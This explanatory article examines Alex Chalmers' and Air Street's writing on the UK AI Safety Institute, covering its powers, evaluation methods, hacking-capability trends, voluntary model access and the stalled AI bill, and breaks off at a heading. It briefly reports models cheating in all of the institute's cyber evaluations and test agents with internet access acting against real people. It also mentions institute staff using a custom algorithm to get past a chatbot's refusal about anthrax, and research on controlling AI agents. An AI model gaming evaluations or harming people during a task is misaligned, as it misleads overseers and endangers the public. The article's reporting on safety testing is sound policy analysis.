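# Alex Chalmers' criticism of the UK AI Safety Institute

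## Alex Chalmers, Air Street and the institute

The UK AI Safety Institute is a government research organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangers to the public. It opened in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both names are abbreviated to AISI. Alex Chalmers writes about technology policy. He has written for Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, in his newsletter Chalmermagne, and for the magazine Works in Progress, where he is an editor.

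Writing under his own name, Chalmers has harshly criticised the record of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The government founded it with a group of universities in the 2010s. It is easy to confuse with AISI because their names are similar, but Air Street's and Chalmermagne's coverage of AISI is mostly favourable.

### How the institute came about

In March 2023 the government set out its policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It planned to rely on sectoral regulation, in which existing bodies regulate AI where people use it. For example, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software used to look for tumours in scans, as it does other medical devices.

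A general-purpose model fits awkwardly into this scheme because hospitals, banks and hackers can all use the same model. In April 2023 the government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce to study such models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led it. According to *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, ministers based it on the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce and wanted it to have the same "agility and delegated authority".

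Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spoke about his plans for AI, which included the new institute, on 26 October 2023, ahead of the first AI Safety Summit. *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), from the foreign affairs think tank Chatham House, predicted that neither the summit nor the institute would deliver an international regulatory framework, though both could be important first steps. Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the taskforce became the institute that month, with Hogarth as its chair.

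*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that UK ministers presented to Parliament, set out the institute's mission. The institute was to "minimise surprise", so that Britain and the rest of the world would be prepared for sudden advances in AI. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that ChatGPT had been a "Sputnik moment", and the paper's case for a state body starts from the same worry about being caught by surprise. AI companies were testing their own models, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge about weapons or national security, which only a government can provide.

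The paper gave the institute three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its safeguards hold. The first ones were to cover four areas:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon;
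- effects on society, including bias and manipulation;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving an operator or making copies of itself.

In 2026, the US company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release. Mythos was then a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Anthropic gave only one body outside the United States, AISI, access to the model for a safety assessment. Within a week, the institute published its evaluation and warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

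### What the institute can and cannot do

AISI could not have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos. The UK government stated in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. It issues no licences and does not certify any system as safe, partly because, as the government conceded in the paper, evaluations may miss the limits of what a model can do. Companies share information with it voluntarily. The institute therefore has no power to stop a developer from launching a model after a bad result.

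The institute's founding document is a command paper, which is a statement of government policy, rather than an Act of Parliament. The AI Security Institute sits within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself today as a research organisation that tests leading systems before their public release and informs policymakers in the UK and allied countries. This arrangement let the government start quickly, but it also lets ministers redirect or shrink the institute without a vote on new legislation.

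Legal powers over products remain with the sectoral regulators. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that runs on a frontier model, AISI may have tested the model, but the medicines regulator still decides whether the tool meets the standard for a medical device. Under its founding paper, the institute supports the white paper's approach by providing evidence.

### Chalmers' work

Chalmers was at Air Street by the autumn of 2023. In a note on the launch of that year's State of AI Report, an annual survey of research, industry, politics and safety, Air Street Capital (2023) thanked him and two colleagues, saying the report "wouldn't have been possible" without them. *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) names Chalmers and Nathan Benaich, the firm's founder, as its two authors. It gives Chalmers' post as Platform Lead and mentions his regular research and commentary for Air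 Street Press, the firm's publication. (A platform role in venture capital usually involves running events, publishing and helping portfolio companies more than choosing investments.) Air Street Capital now credits Benaich as the report's sole author since 2023, which conflicts with the author page of the 2024 edition.

By August 2025 Chalmers had become an editor at Works in Progress, where he covers AI and energy. He has written there about how France built 40 nuclear reactors in a decade. In *The bad science behind expensive nuclear*, he traced the high cost of reactors to a theory of radiation damage that he considers dubious.

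Chalmermagne is the more personal outlet. The newsletter directory Reletter counts 21 issues and names Chalmers as the only writer. He usually writes there about the gap between what British governments announce and what they achieve. One issue opens with the technology secretary's enthusiasm for Barnsley as the country's first "Tech Town", which "mystified and horrified" Chalmers' Twitter timeline. Another criticises a plan for the state to buy "aggressive" stakes in growing companies. Judging by the texts, he has reserved this kind of criticism for the Turing, although the AI Safety Institute, which a prime minister unveiled just before a summit, might seem a likely target.

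### The texts that discuss the institute

The earliest relevant piece, Air Street Press' *Staying the course* (2023), predates the institute. It came out on 17 August 2023, about eleven weeks before the Bletchley summit. *Staying the course* defends the white paper's sectoral approach and welcomes the taskforce as part of it. Air Street Press called the £100 million a "considerable" initial investment and approved of the unit's "clear remit around safety". Chalmers may well have contributed to the essay, given his job, but it has no byline, so its views are attributed here to Air Street.

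Air Street Press' *Sitemap* for 2023 lists three more titles from the same months that touch on the government's AI plans: *The AI Fairy, the Unicorn Kingdom, and the need for real talk*, *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, and *The UK LLM opportunity*, which is about an appearance at the House of Lords. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. All three pieces appeared before the institute opened, so none of them can be a judgement on its work.

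Around the turn of 2025, Air Street Press published *Vibe shifts*, again without a byline, on why the public argument over AI safety had cooled. The essay praised the institute, saying the UK had overcome early scepticism to build a "genuinely world-leading institution". It cited the fact that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were submitting their most powerful models to AISI or its American counterpart before release. This is a good reason to think the institute had won access, but it doesn't show whether the testing changed what the companies did with the models.

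*How not to build an AI Institute* (Muffett, 2025) is a blog repost of Chalmermagne's essay on the Alan Turing Institute, with Alec Muffett's name at the top and a link to Chalmermagne's site at the foot. The reposted text does not name Chalmers, but he is the newsletter's only listed writer, so the essay is attributed to him here. It was in circulation by 27 March 2025, when alexicon (2025) started a forum thread, *What went wrong with the Alan Turing Institute?*, in which readers quoted from it.

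According to the essay, which draws on interviews with unnamed insiders, academics and civil servants, the Turing's problems began with its founding. George Osborne, then chancellor, announced £42 million for a data science institute in 2014 with only vague aims, and the research council in charge gave the job to universities. Academics kept their posts at their own universities and often spent at most a couple of days a week at the Turing, so it never built its own research culture. The founding universities also controlled the board while competing for its grants. In 2019 the five founders paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million, while newer members paid £8 million and received less than £4 million. The institute also missed the rise of large language models, which its publications did not mention until early 2023.

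The essay's history presents AISI as a sign of improvement. The government, "dissatisfied with the advice they received from the universities", set it up to get closer to the work of the leading AI companies. The essay later proposes saving the Turing's well-regarded security research centre, perhaps as a "sister organisation" to AISI. It mentions AISI only in passing and doesn't assess the institute's tests, budget or results. Its approval rests mostly on AISI being inside government and near the frontier companies, while the Turing is neither.

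The contrast is probably too sharp. In the founding paper, the UK government gave its lack of technical understanding as a reason for the new institute but did not blame the universities for it. It also listed the Turing among the bodies whose work AISI's evaluations would build on. Dissatisfaction with academic advice may still have been a motive, since governments rarely state such motives in policy papers, but the essay cites no source for it at that point. Some of the academics concerned saw the change differently. Wendy Hall, a senior computer scientist quoted in the essay, condemned a "tech bro takeover" of AI policy.

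The only signed article in this group is one Chalmers wrote for UnHerd (2025) on 14 August 2025. It repeats the main charges against the Turing, that it had been slow to see the importance of language models and "often seemed to get lost in highly politicized ethics debates". His larger complaint is that ministers called the Turing a national institute but could neither choose its chief executive nor set its strategy, so its leaders could decline when the technology secretary wrote to demand a turn towards defence. The article does not mention AISI. A research unit inside a ministry has the opposite problem, because ministers can change its direction whenever they like.

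None of these texts contains a criticism of AISI signed by Chalmers. The approving remarks come from two unsigned Air Street essays and a newsletter essay attributed to him by inference. Air Street's reservations, also unsigned, are about British AI policy more broadly, including whether regulators have enough expert staff and whether large companies will gain too much influence over them.

### Interests behind the writing

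Air Street has money at stake in how governments treat AI. Air Street Capital invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in companies built on AI, in fields including frontier models, biotechnology, security and defence. In 2023 it announced a second fund of $121 million. Strict licensing rules would raise costs for such companies, and young companies have fewer lawyers to deal with the rules. Air Street Press acknowledged the connection in its 2023 essay, saying it should be "no surprise" that an investor in AI was sceptical of the most pessimistic accounts. It added that this perspective shaped the argument.

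Air Street has a personal tie to the institute that could bias it in the institute's favour. Its founder, Benaich, wrote the State of AI Report with Hogarth from 2018 to 2022, as Air Street Capital confirms. Their last joint edition appeared months before Hogarth took over the taskforce. When Air Street called AISI world-leading, it was praising a body that Benaich's long-standing co-author had chaired. The Chalmermagne essay cites the pair's 2019 report to show that language models were no secret before ChatGPT, and the passage does not mention Hogarth's post at AISI. The copy that Muffett reposted does end with a disclaimer that the views are the writer's own, not an employer's.

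Friendship may not explain the praise. In 2021, when Hogarth was still a co-author, the report already criticised the big AI companies for having small safety teams and spending little on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Air Street's support for a public body that tests models is consistent with that older position. Still, the investor's interest and the personal tie both give Air Street reason to favour an institute that can examine models but not forbid them, which is the kind the government built. Air Street's praise is therefore weaker evidence, and a complaint from it would deserve more attention than usual.

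## Whether the institute should focus on frontier models and catastrophic risk

In *Staying the course*, Air Street Press defended regulating AI where people use it. It also welcomed the unit that became AISI, which tests models before the public uses them. These positions conflict less than they appear to.

### The argument from context

The Air Street Press essay starts from the view that a regulator should not try to reduce the chance of harm to zero. People use many dangerous things every day under light controls, because the things are useful, few people misuse them and most take care. Restrictions often reduce the benefit too, so someone has to weigh the harm prevented against the benefit lost.

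On this view, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Its risks vary greatly with context, and the people who know each context are best placed to deal with them. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees privacy, should therefore deal with facial recognition, as it had already begun to do. Parliament can give regulators new powers when existing ones prove inadequate.

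Air Street used the personal computer as an example. Britain extended existing consumer standards and legislated when specific problems arose, as with the Computer Misuse Act, which made unauthorised access to computers a crime in 1990. It never created a "Government Office for the PC" or passed a precautionary law on computing in general. The comparison is fair, but the Computer Misuse Act came after the hacking. Waiting makes sense if the first incidents are small enough to learn from. People who worry about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, doubt that the first incidents will be that small.

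In the essay, Air Street cited the EU's AI Act as a warning. The original text, drafted in 2019 and 2020, left out foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. Legislators added rules for them late and, in Air Street's view, badly. Air Street also argued that a dedicated AI regulator in each country would compete with existing regulators for a small pool of experts.

Air Street Press was sceptical about the gravest warnings, but it suggested that Britain could support an "evaluation ecosystem" and make red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) normal. It supported the light approach partly because of what models could do in 2023, and it accepted that the government might have to tighten the rules as they improved. Air Street was arguing against a new set of rules for AI as such, which is not an objection to a public body that studies the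 worst risks.

By January 2025, Air Street Press's doubts had become more specific. Its essay *Vibe shifts* described AI biorisk, the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, as "more hypothetical than real". It also described agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, as "too brittle" for many of the sophisticated crimes that people had predicted. Biology and agents are two of AISI's main subjects, yet the same essay praised the institute. Perhaps Air Street Press thought it was worth paying someone to measure a danger it expected to be small, though it didn't say so.

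No signed essay by Chalmers that has come to light says which risks AISI should study.

### What a test before release can show

If risk depends on context, a test of a general model seems to measure the wrong thing. For example, the safety of a hospital's diagnostic tool built on a frontier model depends on which patients it is used for, how good the scans are, and whether a tired doctor checks its answers. Testing the model in a laboratory before release can't show any of that. At most, a test might show that the model is bad at reading scans.

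If the same model can break into a computer network without help, the attacker chooses the context in which it is used. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can still lose its records to someone who uses one, and the medicines regulator has no power over the attacker. Criminal law applies only after the attack, and only if the police can find the culprit. The period before release is one of the few chances to learn about the danger in advance.

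Even then, nobody can predict from a test how many attacks will follow, because that depends on who gets the model, how well its safeguards hold and how well the targets defend themselves. Defenders can still use the results to decide what to prepare for.

The argument from context is therefore strong only where harm comes through a user whom some regulator already supervises. AISI has good reason to work on hacking, weapons and loss of control because they fit poorly into any one regulator's sector, but that doesn't mean they are the largest risks from AI.

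Ritchie goes further in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, calling for rules on the most powerful models themselves. Ritchie argues that if engineers thought a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing, the state would regulate how planes are designed, not just how they are used. This is a good reply to anyone who would regulate only the use of AI. But aviation authorities can judge a design using agreed tests and decades of crash data, and a regulator of AI models would have to start without them.

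### The institute's own case

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes four kinds of test. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow picture of what a model knows. Experts use the results to decide where to probe, then try to draw out dangerous abilities or break the safeguards. In a "human uplift" study, researchers compare what people can do with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine. In an agent evaluation, they give the model tools and see how far it gets with a long task.

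The uplift study comes closest to answering the objection about context, because it measures the difference a model makes to a person with a particular aim. A model that only repeats what anyone could find online provides no uplift, even if its answers sound expert.

AISI calls its work a "secondary check" and has said that it cannot test every model. It picks those most likely to have harmful abilities, judging partly by the computing power used in training and by how widely available the model will be. It tests for risks that are "both significant and plausible" and that its staff or partners know how to test.

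This selection would probably miss an old, cheap model inside a badly designed hospital tool. That is acceptable if the medicines regulator catches it, but Air Street itself worried about whether such regulators could get the expertise. It suggested looser pay rules for technical staff, like those at ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research.

Some of AISI's early work did simulate a specific use of a model. In one experiment, a model played a friend giving careers advice to fictional teenagers. When a teenager liked French and history, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less well off. AISI later dropped bias from its remit.

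In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist and a former leader of research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave a broader reason for the focus on advanced AI. He thought that safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that every existing technical method still had major hurdles to clear before anyone could rely on it. He also thought that market pressure pushed companies towards speed, and that governments could help them coordinate on safer choices, but only if someone informed governments of the risks. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, expressed a similar worry about how fast the technology moves compared with the institutions that must respond.

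In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave about two years after he started, Irving acknowledged that the evidence is uneven and placed risks on a spectrum from "present today" to "has yet to appear". Developers agree on the details of the threat from biological misuse and have built safeguards, which AISI can try to break. But people disagree widely about whether loss of control is plausible. When AISI began its research on controlling AI agents, no developer had defences in place, so its staff had to simulate defences and then attack them.

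A sceptic could fairly call both the problem and the solutions in this research imaginary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring of this kind, and it would have been awkward to start studying it only then. Irving wants work on both present and possible risks, but he doesn't say how much should go to each, which is what critics of AISI's focus mostly care about.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

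The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, shares Air Street's premise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. *Safety first?*, which it published on 17 May 2024, when AISI was six months old, argued that safety is not an inherent property of an AI system. Testers of a cancer drug or an aeroplane engine know roughly how people will use it, whereas a test of GPT-4 reveals little about the safety of an app built on it.

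It also criticised the tests themselves. Developers can train a model on the questions testers will ask, or choose tests on which it does well. Small changes after a test can alter a model's behaviour or undo its safety features, so the public might get a different version from the one AISI examined.

Air Street saw the importance of context as a reason to hold back from making new laws. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to join sectoral regulators in testing products in use, perhaps beginning with AI tools the government was piloting. It also wanted Parliament to give AISI and the regulators powers to demand access to models and training data, and to block releases that appear too unsafe. It based this proposal on medicine, where a company can't sell a drug until a regulator approves it.

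If testing a model reveals little about how safe it will be in use, the test is a weak reason to ban the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute answers that legal powers would help to produce better tests, because regulators who can refuse approval can also set the standards. This seems right for products with a definite purpose, such as the Institute's example of voice-cloning systems, but it is less convincing for a general model, which has no single intended use to be judged against. The best case for a power to block general models rests on abilities like hacking, where context matters least, and AISI was already testing for those.

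In ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute's spokesperson Strait called AI safety evaluations "worth investing in", provided that legislation and enforcement back them up.

### How fast hacking skills are growing

In early 2024 the evidence of danger was modest. AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits had found only a limited number of tasks in which a language model might help a novice attacker. In a demonstration by the research group METR, an AI agent tried to steal a student's login details. It researched the student and drafted an email but couldn't finish setting up an account to send it from. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI's later verdict that the best models of that period "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

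AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures the change since then. AISI collected self-contained hacking tasks and defined each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

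In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The first rate would make the tasks nearly three times as long after a year, and the second almost six times. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

The exact rate is uncertain, but rapid growth is hard to dispute. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure its limit. To keep results comparable, AISI also allowed each model just 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task, which understates what a model could do with more tokens. In a later post, AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models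 appear to improve. It also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which is another reason not to rely on scores alone. Still, leaving out any one model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks imply a similar figure of 4.2 months.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts, and solved a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. It did better than the version AISI first tested, which supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's point about changing versions. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

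AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, partly removes that reservation. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately build in a way to break in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what they can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

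Safeguards on frontier models matter less once similar skills appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier on hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Testing a frontier model therefore gives defenders some warning of what will soon be widely available. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation "for all organisations".

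The tests carry risks of their own. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people, and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

Air Street's remark that agents were too brittle for serious misuse was reasonable in January 2025, but for hacking it was out of date by the spring of 2026. Its remark about biology is harder to judge. The AI Security Institute can test hacking by letting a model attack a simulated company from start to finish, but it can't let someone build a biological weapon to see whether a model's advice works. In December 2025 the institute reported that frontier models had far surpassed experts with PhDs, who scored 38%, on its biology questions. It also said that knowledge alone falls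 well short of the help a PhD researcher gives in the laboratory, although models had made considerable progress at planning experiments and fixing ones that go wrong.

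## Dealings with AI companies and value for money

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees. In 2023 Air Street Press counted this as a strength of the British approach. At the end of *Staying the course*, it described the deal in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised Sunak early access to their most powerful models, and noted that he got it "without having to pass a single sentence of legislation".

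Air Street was warier of what the large companies might want in return. In July 2023 the biggest of them set up the Frontier Model Forum to shape best practice and deal with governments. To join, a company had to show a commitment to safety and have already deployed a frontier model, and the Forum defined both terms. Air Street thought it looked like "a closed shop" that shut out smaller businesses and open-source projects. Air Street invests in such businesses, but its complaint is still reasonable.

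Air Street was concerned about regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to favour the interests of the companies it oversees. It argued that the state needs its own experts because companies and campaign groups all have agendas. This was one reason Air Street wanted looser pay rules for technical staff.

Chalmers does not appear to have published a signed article on AISI's cost or its closeness to the AI companies, though his newsletter essay on the Alan Turing Institute approves of that closeness.

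### How voluntary access works

The developer decides whether to give testers a model before release, so it has a lot of influence over how much time they get. The Star describes four AISI staff in an office on Parliament Square in May 2026, trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes only part of its results because, it says, the findings often contain sensitive material. It doesn't certify models, so a company can't truthfully advertise one as approved by AISI, however well the tests went.

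If a company refuses to give AISI access to a model before release, AISI can test it afterwards, when anyone can use it, but can't penalise the company. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access they had agreed to. That month AISI said that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts could be true, since AISI could have tested one company's model early while others withheld access.

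A committee of MPs also found that AISI had been unable to get some models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. The government could do this at little expense and without a new law. This would work less well against a company that agrees to a test but sends the model two days before launch, so the government would also need to publish when each model arrived and how long the testers had it.

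Access later improved. In 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that Britain's access to frontier models before release was "really, really unique". ITPro's *Reports* notes that he thought only the United States had the same access. This supports Air Street's view that a government can get much of what it wants by asking. It is weaker evidence that asking will always be enough, because the companies have cooperated while ministers were promising a law. Some may have hoped that cooperating would make the law unnecessary.

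Voluntary access is also least reliable when the stakes are highest, because a company that is behind its rivals and has doubts about its new model has the most to lose from a delay. Ritchie wants pre-release testing to be compulsory for the most powerful models, and complains that Britain has "stronger safety standards for sandwiches". He argues that most frontier companies have already accepted voluntary principles that could largely serve as the rules. If so, a law would add little burden for the cooperative companies and would mainly affect the others. The harder problem is that the leading developers are mostly American. Britain could require testing before a model is sold there, but a company might then launch late in Britain, or not at all.

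### The promised law

Labour entered the 2024 election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". At London Tech Week that June, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary a month later, said Labour would require frontier AI companies to release their safety data. *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*, a commentary by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis, quotes him as saying the aim was to put the standards of the existing voluntary code into law.

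In July 2024 the new government promised AISI a statutory footing, meaning a basis in an Act of Parliament. This is separate from regulating AI companies. An Act could protect AISI from a minister who wanted to close it and still leave developers free to refuse tests. Parliament could also require developers to submit their models while keeping AISI as an ordinary part of a government department.

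Ministers then gradually stopped talking about a bill or statutory powers for the institute. In March 2025 an MP asked about regulatory powers for the institute, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In July 2025 another MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention a bill or the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

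By September, PoliticsHome's opinion article *The stakes are too high* (2025) was urging Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, to deliver the bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. In a debate that December, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), a speaker regretted that there would be no AI bill that session and asked for a stronger statutory remit for AISI. In April 2026, Narayan still described AISI's role as building an evidence base for government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

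Under Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, the government has sounded more willing to act. Narayan told Reuters he would consider compulsory testing if it seemed the right way to keep the public safe. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is awkward for him because the four factory inspectors had a right to enter the mills, while AISI's hundred or so technical experts need an invitation.

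In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Muncaster (2026) called the legislative part of Narayan's plans "tweaks" in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Later that month, Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

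On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage their risks. At home, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces a cabinet committee on AI and a commitment to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. It includes no statutory footing for AISI and no duty on developers to hand over models, so as of early December 2026 the government has not kept the promise of July 2024.

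### Independence from the companies

AISI has some protection against capture. The government pays for it, so no AI company can cut its budget. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic before he led the taskforce, and he sold his stake. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented the institute as a place to study dangerous models away from the conflicts of interest that researchers face in industry.

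Selling shares deals with only one kind of conflict of interest. Many of AISI's staff came from the companies whose models they test, and some will presumably want to go back. Jade Leung, its vice-chair and chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and has also been the prime minister's AI adviser. People with this background know where a company's tests are likely to be weak, and the government would have few other candidates if it refused to hire them. But they may also share the companies' assumptions about which risks matter and which precautions are reasonable. Air Street proposed expertise inside government as a remedy for capture, but most expertise in frontier AI has to come from the industry.

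The government also has other dealings with the companies. In February 2025, AISI's parent department, DSIT, announced a government agreement with Anthropic on the same day that AISI changed its name (DSIT, 2025).

The most serious threat to AISI's independence is probably its need for continued access to companies' models. The AI Security Institute lists "privileged access" to companies' development methods among its advantages. A company that dislikes a published report can delay access to its next model, and everyone at AISI knows this. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding to keep its access, and its published warnings about hacking were blunt. But outsiders can't check. When AISI withholds a result, they can't tell whether it did so to keep a dangerous method secret or to spare a company embarrassment.

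A legal right to test models would help, because a company could no longer punish a harsh report by withholding its next model. Establishing AISI in law without that right would not prevent such retaliation, although it could protect AISI from pressure by ministers. *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* (Margetts, McBride and Mökander, 2024) summarises a report that recommended keeping AISI independent while leaving most regulation to existing sectoral bodies. Air Street wanted a similar arrangement in 2023.

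### The comparison with the Alan Turing Institute

*How not to build an AI Institute* is the best available guide to how Chalmers judges a public research body. A note under his August 2025 UnHerd article names him as the author of Chalmermagne, which confirms that he wrote *How not to build an AI Institute*.

In the text that Muffett reposted, Chalmers writes that the Turing had spent more than £250 million since it was founded. He mainly criticizes what the country got in return. During the pandemic, a government official asked the Turing for technical analysis related to Covid. The work took 18 months, by which time it was no longer useful, and the official thought a competent team could have done it in one month. The Turing also did commercial projects, including flight demand forecasts with British Airways and game recommendations for Samsung. Chalmers asks why a national institute was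 doing this work when the companies could have hired academics or consultants, though he doesn't dispute its quality.

He is kinder to the Turing's security research centre, which had a clear purpose, followed frontier research and gave specific advice. He also prefers tools that other people can use. Canada's Vector Institute had released open-source software that finds and corrects biased training data, while the Turing had built a closed bias classifier for Accenture.

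AISI would do fairly well by these standards. It employs its own researchers, follows the frontier closely and gives away much of its software. It also published its assessment of Mythos within a week, which compares well with 18 months. Chalmers has not made this comparison, and he might object to parts of AISI's work that he has never discussed.

One of his criticisms of the Turing also applies to AISI. According to one of his sources, the Turing's founding universities were both "customers and suppliers". Those universities governed the Turing and received its budget. AI companies do neither at AISI, but they supply the models it needs and benefit if its tests reassure the public. Chalmers seems less worried about this than Air Street was in 2023. He complains that only one of the 25 people on the Turing's advisory boards worked for a frontier AI company. Appointing more may be good advice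 for a research institute that has lost touch with its field, but it is riskier for a body that tests those companies' products.

His account of the Turing is also one-sided. He calls an official review of it "politely scathing" about governance, finances and strategy. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) confirms the criticism of governance, but reports that the independent panel also found "clear value" in the Turing's work and wanted a stronger funding settlement for it. Whether the Turing seems to be good value for money depends on which results a reviewer counts.

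### What the money buys

AISI says it receives £66 million a year. At that rate it would take less than four years to spend a quarter of a billion pounds, roughly the Turing's total over a decade. It had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. In 2025 its job advertisements offered the most senior researchers up to £145,000, more than half of it as a technical allowance on top of a civil service salary. Air Street had asked for this kind of flexibility over pay. Leading AI companies still pay far more.

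AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, but it shares them with other researchers. In the November 2026 Budget, Burnham's government announced another £500 million to cover the testing of frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of this money AISI will get.

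In return, AISI has produced software, research and private warnings to companies. In May 2024 it released Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, which other testers can use instead of writing their own. In June 2026 it released parts of the research software behind its own tests, and a benchmark called RealityTest, which tests in five languages whether an AI system tells users it is an AI when they ask. AISI works with similar bodies in other countries, including Australia's.

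AISI's private warnings to AI companies may matter most. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. Changes to a company's product are better evidence of influence than a list of publications. But the claim comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in appearing cooperative and might have found some of the flaws itself.

Whether AISI is worth its £66 million budget depends on what it achieves. The budget would be good value if the institute helped to prevent one major attack on the health service, but poor value if it mostly repeated tests that the companies had already run. The number of reports or tested models is a weak measure of value, because AISI could raise both by doing easier work.

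A better measure would start with what AISI found that the developer had missed. Suppose it reports ten flaws in a model and the company already knew about nine. The value of the test then depends on how much harm the tenth could have done, whether the company fixed it before release, and whether a private evaluator would have found it for less. The government could check that last point by giving AISI and an outside group the same model and comparing what each finds.

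Warnings to defenders need a different measure. If AISI reports that a frontier model can break into a certain kind of network, the useful measure is how many organisations strengthened their defences before criminals had a similar model. AISI can't take all the credit for these improvements, but it could at least ask the organisations what they did with its findings.

Because AISI keeps some results secret, someone with confidential access would have to do part of this work. An audit body or a parliamentary committee could see the full record and publish a summary. However, MPs have had trouble getting even a meeting. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to ask him to arrange one urgently, because its July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

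## The change of name in February 2025

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute three days after a summit in Paris ended with governments divided over AI. He promised that the institute's work would stay the same. Critics doubted this for different reasons, and readers can now check the promise against almost two years of the institute's work.

### From Paris to Munich

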